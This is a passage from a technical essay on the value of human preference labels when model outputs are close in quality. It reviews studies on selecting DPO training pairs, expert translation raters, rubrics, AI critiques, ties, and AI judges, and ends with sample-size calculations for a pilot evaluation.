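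A leading developer may not benefit in this way from improving the chosen answers. If its own model already writes the best text available, the chosen answer in each pair will be only slightly better than what the model usually produces, and the training signal has to come mainly from the labels. A separate reward model doesn't benefit either, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, which stays the same if both answers improve equally.

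### Two opposite rules for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on pairs for which a model predicts a small gap. They scored each pair with a model already trained with DPO and kept the tenth of the data in which the chosen answer had the smallest predicted lead. Their argument is the one given at the start of this section, that when the predicted gap is zero, the push is 0.5 and the model is as uncertain as it can be about the label.

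They tested the rule on SHP, a dataset with human labels, and on three datasets labelled by automated systems. On SHP, a model trained on the selected tenth had a length-controlled win rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 16.6 for a random tenth and 17.8 for the full dataset. On the other three, the selected tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The results for reward models were similar overall, with one large exception. On the Skywork dataset, a reward model trained on the selected tenth was right on 61 per cent of reasoning questions, compared with 84 per cent for one trained on the full dataset.

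The selected pairs may not have been nearly equal, even by the predicted gap. The method selects pairs with the lowest gaps first, counting negative gaps as the lowest, so it starts with pairs in which the scoring model most strongly favours the rejected answer. Pairs with negative gaps may be common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model agreed with only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels in four public datasets, including UltraFeedback, a version of which Qi and colleagues also used. If the scoring model Qi and colleagues used disagreed with the labels as often, every pair they selected from UltraFeedback would have had a negative gap. Their experiment would then show the value of labels that contradict a model's scores, not of labels on close pairs.

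Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half, then swapped the halves. A high loss means that the model favoured the chosen answer only slightly or favoured the rejected one, so the loss ranks pairs by the same kind of gap that Qi and colleagues used. But Gao and colleagues removed the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss instead of selecting it. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for a model based on Mistral-7B, and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for one based on Llama-3-8B.

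To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs in another dataset. This didn't help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If raters or an AI judge had been guessing, about half the labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal.

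There is better evidence that some hard pairs contain real information that small models can't use. Among three models from the same family, the one with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64 per cent of the data, and the one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81 per cent. If the harder pairs were pure noise, they shouldn't become more useful to a larger model. The percentages come from curves fitted to scattered results, so the exact values are uncertain.

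Qi and colleagues report that their rule beat one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but the comparison isn't a fair test. Qi and colleagues used only 10 per cent of the data for every method. Gao and colleagues had kept half because they found that training on too small a share of the easiest pairs also gives poor results. The two groups also used different models to score difficulty and trained different models. Applying both rules to the same model, at several dataset sizes, would show how much of the conflict comes from these choices.

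| Study | Source of the labels | How the study measured the gap | Training pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward model | Same reward model | Wide gap, but not the widest |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward model | Same reward model | Best chosen answers, whatever the gap |
| Qi and colleagues | People in one main dataset, automated systems in three | Separate model trained with DPO | Lowest or most negative gap |
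| Gao and colleagues | Mainly AI models | Models trained on the other half of the data | Wide or moderate gap |

Most of these results fit the earlier calculations. Pairs with very small differences give a weak or unreliable signal, and pairs with extreme differences mostly repeat what the model has already learned. A pair with a small predicted gap is valuable when its label is reliable, because the model can still learn from it. A pair whose gap looks small to raters may not be, because its label is less reliable. None of the four studies had raters report how large a difference they saw, so they can't show directly what human labels on near-equal pairs are worth.

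### Scoring answers of similar quality

A reward model that has learned from many comparisons must still score new answers, including ones that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues tested how well models do this, using unusually detailed human ratings. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of 500 pairs. The researchers then measured how well these ratings correlated with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four AI judges.

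The correlations were lower than in the full set both among answers that people had rated similarly and among answers on which raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. Reinforcement learning would then push a model towards one of these answers even though people do not prefer it to the others.

Part of the drop would have happened even if the reward models were no worse at judging similar answers. Correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows, because the same amount of error then accounts for more of the variation. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.60 with human ratings over a wide range of answers. If the spread in quality halves and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35. The finding by Jiang and colleagues therefore shows that these scores are a poor guide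 to choosing between similar answers, but not that the reward models make larger errors on them.

### Do human labels lose value as the model improves?

None of these studies directly measured how the value of human labels changes as the model being rated improves. The closest evidence comes from Touvron and colleagues, whose raters marked more pairs as "unsure" as Llama 2-Chat improved, yet whose reward models were still becoming more accurate with additional data when collection ended.

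The growth in batch size could explain how both trends occurred together. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, about 45 times as many. By the inverse-square rule, that increase could make up for a fall in label accuracy from 80 per cent to between 54 and 55 per cent. The overall curve therefore doesn't show whether a label from the last batch was as informative as one from the first.

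New labels cover the kind of text the model now writes, which can offset their lower reliability. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it never sees outputs from the latest version of the model. Pan and colleagues found a related benefit in DPO. When they mixed in 10 per cent of pairs whose rejected answers came from the model they were training, its win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent. The gain was only about two points when the chosen answers in the rest of the data were poor.

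A developer could measure the value of the labels themselves by having the same raters judge equal numbers of answers to the same prompts from successive versions of a model. It could then train copies of the same reward model, one on each set of labels, and test them on new outputs from the latest version, with errors planted in some so that the correct judgment is known. Repeating the training with different amounts of data would show how many labels on the newest outputs are needed to match a given number on older ones.

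## What can be done when raters no longer see the difference?

In Thurstone's model, how often a rater picks the better output depends on the quality gap between the outputs divided by the noise in the rater's judgments. A team can reduce the noise with better raters or a better task, or widen the gap with prompts that make the outputs differ more. It can also extract more information from the labels it already has, or replace some of them with automatic tests and AI judges.

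### Professionals who mark errors

The best evidence for changing the raters comes from translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate human and machine translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation. The professionals saw whole documents, highlighted each error, and labeled its category and severity. A major error normally added five points to the score and a minor one added one point, so lower scores were better.

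For Chinese to English, the conference's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation, and ranked the crowd's second-place system ninth. Part of the difference may come from the task, because the crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give overall scores from 0 to 6, without marking errors. On English to German, the crowd's average scores for the ten translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. The professionals' overall scores ranked the translations nearly the same way as error marking did, so most of the improvement seems to come from using professional raters.

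The paper recommends error marking for systems that are close in quality. It cites two Chinese–English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on overall marks but further apart on error scores. However, the error scale is longer, and as a share of the range across all the machine systems, the two gaps were similar, at about 29 and 35 per cent.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, tested newer systems. They took a human translation and seven leading machine translations of the same English texts into Russian, and compared three groups of raters:

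| | Conference raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Statistically distinct groups among the eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The in-house raters followed nearly the same procedure as the conference raters. They were native Russian speakers with good English, but did not need a degree or experience in translation. Most of the gain therefore required neither professionals nor a new marking scheme. Having more time is a likely reason for it, though the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the choice of people. Collecting more hurried ratings would probably have helped less, since the conference's full dataset separated only one more group.

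Raters who tell more translations apart don't necessarily put them in the right order. The in-house raters placed the human translation third, while the professionals placed it first. The in-house raters had instructions to judge mainly whether a translation kept the meaning. The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately, and the human translation came third on accuracy but first on fluency.

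Error marking is also less reliable for minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* measured how much the passages people marked overlapped, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The figure was 0.51 for all errors and 0.33 for minor ones, and agreement on which segments had no errors was only 0.10. The low agreement on minor errors matters because they increasingly decide the order of closely ranked systems. Where tastes differ, hiring specialists changes the standard for judging the text as well as the noise in the ratings. In fiction, for example, trained and general readers had opposite preferences.

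### Rubrics or direct comparison?

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 51 lawyers judged legal work better by comparing two answers directly or by using a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

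| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of the higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The advantage looks larger in the rank correlations than it is for a single judgement, because the correlations pool everyone's judgements on a task. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If votes are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93 per cent of the time when each vote is right 66.9 per cent of the time, and about 64 per cent of the time when each is right 54.2 per cent of the time.

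The better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs, had lawyers judge them, and estimated that about 66 per cent of the preference for better answers was associated with length. If all of that were bias, direct comparison would favour the better answer only about 56 per cent of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2 per cent. But some of the extra length may have been useful detail, and length may also have raised the rubric scores.

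The rubrics did badly partly because answers from two different levels received the same points on a criterion in about three quarters of cases. Raters who mark errors can note any fault, including those a rubric misses because its author didn't expect them. The result therefore isn't evidence against error marking, or against a rubric that better fits the differences between answers.

Raters can also mark errors and compare outputs at the same time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in several Japanese translations side by side. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of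 1.9, so they may have been less thorough. With four translations, they were slower and scored less consistently than with three.

### Harder prompts and practical tests

If two models answer easy questions equally well, even an excellent rater can't use those questions to tell which model is better. Harder prompts can reveal differences, but not always between the models a team wants to compare. Freitag and colleagues found that machine translations came close to human quality on some documents and fell far short on others. The machine systems all tended to struggle with the same documents, so those documents would be better for distinguishing human translations from machine translations than for comparing the systems with each other.

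Harder prompts can also make the outputs harder to judge. If a harder prompt doubles both the quality gap between two outputs and the noise in raters' judgments, raters will pick the better output no more often than they did on an easier one.

In a practical test, people use a text instead of judging it. Freitag and colleagues mention two such tests for translation. In one, readers answer comprehension questions about the translated text. In the other, researchers remove words from a human translation, and readers fill the gaps using the machine translation as a hint. Both tests have an answer key, and a fluent mistake can lead readers to a wrong answer even if they never notice the mistake.

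These tests need many participants when the texts are nearly equal. Suppose 80 per cent of readers complete a task correctly with one model's instructions and 82 per cent with another's. Detecting that difference with 90 per cent power takes about 8,100 readers in each of two separate groups. The tests also measure only what the questions cover, so they suit instructions and factual answers better than poems.

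### Showing the rater a critique

A rater who misses a wrong dose may see it immediately once someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested this idea on code by training a model, CriticGPT, to describe mistakes in ChatGPT's programs. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. But the model sometimes described bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who edited its comments caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

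Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured how often raters accept marks for errors that aren't there. They gave professional translators texts with errors already marked and asked them to delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same translator, a different translator or an AI system, and the researchers didn't reveal which.

Revision helped even without AI. Translators who revised their own marks added 30 per cent more marks on Chinese to English and 41 per cent more on English to German. Agreement also rose, with two translators ranking a pair of German translations the same way about 57 per cent of the time before revision and about 65 per cent after. Starting from AI marks generally brought translators closer to colleagues who had revised human marks, and took 12 per cent less time than starting from nothing on Chinese to English and 2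 per cent less on English to German.

To test for false alarms, the researchers added false marks for major errors to one document in each language pair, at places where none of three translators had marked anything. Translators kept 12.8 per cent of the false marks unchanged on Chinese to English and 24.8 per cent on English to German. One translator kept 78.8 per cent. These figures may understate the risk from AI critiques, because the false marks were placed at random and had no explanation. A plausible argument for a nonexistent mistake would be harder to reject.

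Raters can also fail to notice when an AI judge is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29 per cent of those wrong by two.

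The effect of AI help also depends on what the AI shows raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. When they saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy improved where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

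### Recording ties and strength of preference

A team can get better training data from the same raters by letting them declare ties. A tie can count as half a vote for each output. If s is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two outputs and σ is the logistic function, the slope of the loss with respect to s is then σ(s) − ½. If a rater who sees no difference has to choose, the slope is σ(s) − 1 or σ(s) with equal probability. The average is the same, but the forced choice adds noise. For example, when the model already scores both outputs equally, a forced choice pushes the scores apart in a random direction, whereas a tie leaves them unchanged.

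Like a coin-toss label, though, a tie can still weaken a correct distinction that the model has already learned.

Recording how strongly raters prefer an output can also help, but not every measure of strength works. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest within groups where the measure means roughly the same thing, such as comparisons by one rater. They then train a reward model to reproduce that order. For two comparisons, let s₁ and s₂ be the model's score gaps between the chosen and rejected outputs, with the stronger preference first. Training maximises

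e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 represents a gap of zero. Both comparisons should have a larger gap than that, so the model still learns which output won. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 give a value of 0.46, and the same gaps in the wrong order give 0.14, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both orders.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, the dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. Using agreement among the four raters raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time did not help.

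Measuring agreement is expensive because it requires several judgements per pair, though a team that already has them can use them at no extra cost. The experiment doesn't show whether a team starting from nothing should collect four judgements on each pair or one on four times as many pairs. The method also discards ties, which might have been the clearest sign of a weak preference.

### Letting a small model choose the pairs

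Another approach is to give uncertain pairs less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on 30 per cent of a dataset's human labels. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs, and a larger model learned from those labels through DPO. Each pair's weight depended on the gap g between the small model's scores for the two outputs:

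weight = 2 × (σ(g) − ½)

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.76. The researchers also tried keeping only the most confident pairs. The table compares both methods against training on all the human labels. It gives the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the same model's answer before DPO.

| Larger model and data | All human labels | Most confident 30% of pairs | Weighted pairs |
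|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Afzali and colleagues say that using only the most confident pairs works substantially better than full human labelling. These results support this for harmlessness, but not for helpfulness or the combined data. Weighting did better than human labels in five of the six cases.

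Even the results for weighting are uncertain. Each comes from a single run, and an automated reward model made every judgement. The starting models also differed, because before DPO the researchers trained each larger model on the answers its own label source had chosen. They then measured improvement over that starting model, so gains would have been easier to achieve with a label source that produced a worse one.

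A small model may still provide better labels than the people it learned from, because individual raters make random errors and a model trained on thousands of their choices can average out many of them. Averaging does not remove a preference that most raters share, such as a liking for longer text. The model may even be most confident on the pairs where that preference is easiest to apply.

### Automatic tests and AI judges

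Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can run tests on code or compare an arithmetic answer with the correct one, and its results don't become noisier as models improve. But tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so two programs that pass every test may still differ in how easy they are to read.

For open-ended text, the usual substitute for human raters is an AI judge, which developers often validate by measuring its agreement with human labels. This validation fails when people can't tell the outputs apart. The earlier formula for agreement between a reward model and its labels also applies to a judge, and it gives 50 per cent agreement when raters do no better than chance, however good the judge is.

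| Raters correct | Agreement with a perfect judge | Agreement with a judge that is right 75% of the time | Agreement with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An AI judge might be much better than people at judging near-equal pairs, but measuring its agreement with those people can't show this. Good agreement on easier pairs isn't enough to show this either. For example, the story judge that chose the reasoning model in 98.3 per cent of pairs had matched older human ratings fairly well.

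Choosing the judge that agrees most with people can also select for their biases. Suppose raters pick the longer of two near-equal answers 60 per cent of the time, although length is unrelated to quality. A judge that always picks the longer answer will agree with them 60 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge will agree only 50 per cent.

To show that a judge is better than ordinary raters, a team needs a more reliable standard than those raters' labels. Freitag and colleagues used the professionals' error marks as that standard, and several automatic measures matched those marks better than the conference's human ratings did. This is good evidence that the measures were better than the conference's raters, but not that they were better than the professionals.

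Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of an AI judge and human raters against labels from more careful human fact-checkers. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters and 80.6 per cent for majority votes. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, majority votes were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when people also saw the search evidence. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using results on the same sentences.

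Planted errors can serve as an answer key for training raters. They can also be used to test a judge, though not on matters of taste.

### A pilot with a 52 per cent win rate and 30 per cent ties

Suppose a team compares a new model with its current one on 200 prompts. Raters declare 60 ties, and the new model wins 73 of the other 140 comparisons, or 52 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 60 per cent, so this test doesn't show which model is better.

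If the true win rate is 52 per cent, the sample-size rule requires 6,575 decisive votes for 90 per cent power. With 30 per cent ties, the team would need about 9,400 comparisons, which would take more than 300 hours at two minutes each. Before paying for this, the team should find out whether its raters can see differences that matter. It could take 50 good answers, plant a realistic error in a copy of each, and mix the resulting pairs in with the ordinary ones.

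If the raters often miss the planted errors, collecting more votes from them would be a poor use of money. The team should instead have specialists mark errors in both models' answers. If specialists favoured the new model 60 per cent of the time, 263 decisive verdicts would be enough to detect the preference. Checking two answers per verdict would take about 55 hours at the Russian translators' pace of 6.3 minutes per text. The specialists might also find no difference, so the team should start with a small sample.

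If the raters catch nearly all the planted errors but still declare many ties, the models are probably close in quality on these prompts. The team could then test for equivalence. With a margin of five points either way and a true win rate of 52 per cent, this takes about 2,400 decisive votes, or 3,400 comparisons including ties. If the team would accept either model, it can skip this test and choose the cheaper or faster model. If it cares about a particular use, such as medical questions, it should write harder prompts for that use and run a new pilot.

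The decision is different if the team wants the labels as training data, because a model with a 52 per cent win rate may still be clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. To check, the team can have a second rater judge about 135 of the pairs. If ties are independent, both raters will name a winner in about 66, enough to distinguish 70 per cent agreement from 50 per cent.

If two raters agree on about 70 per cent of pairs, the noisy-rater model implies that each label is right about 82 per cent of the time. The decisive labels are then worth keeping, unless both raters are following a cue such as length. If agreement is near 50 per cent, the team should leave these pairs out of training and spend the money on prompts where the answers differ more.
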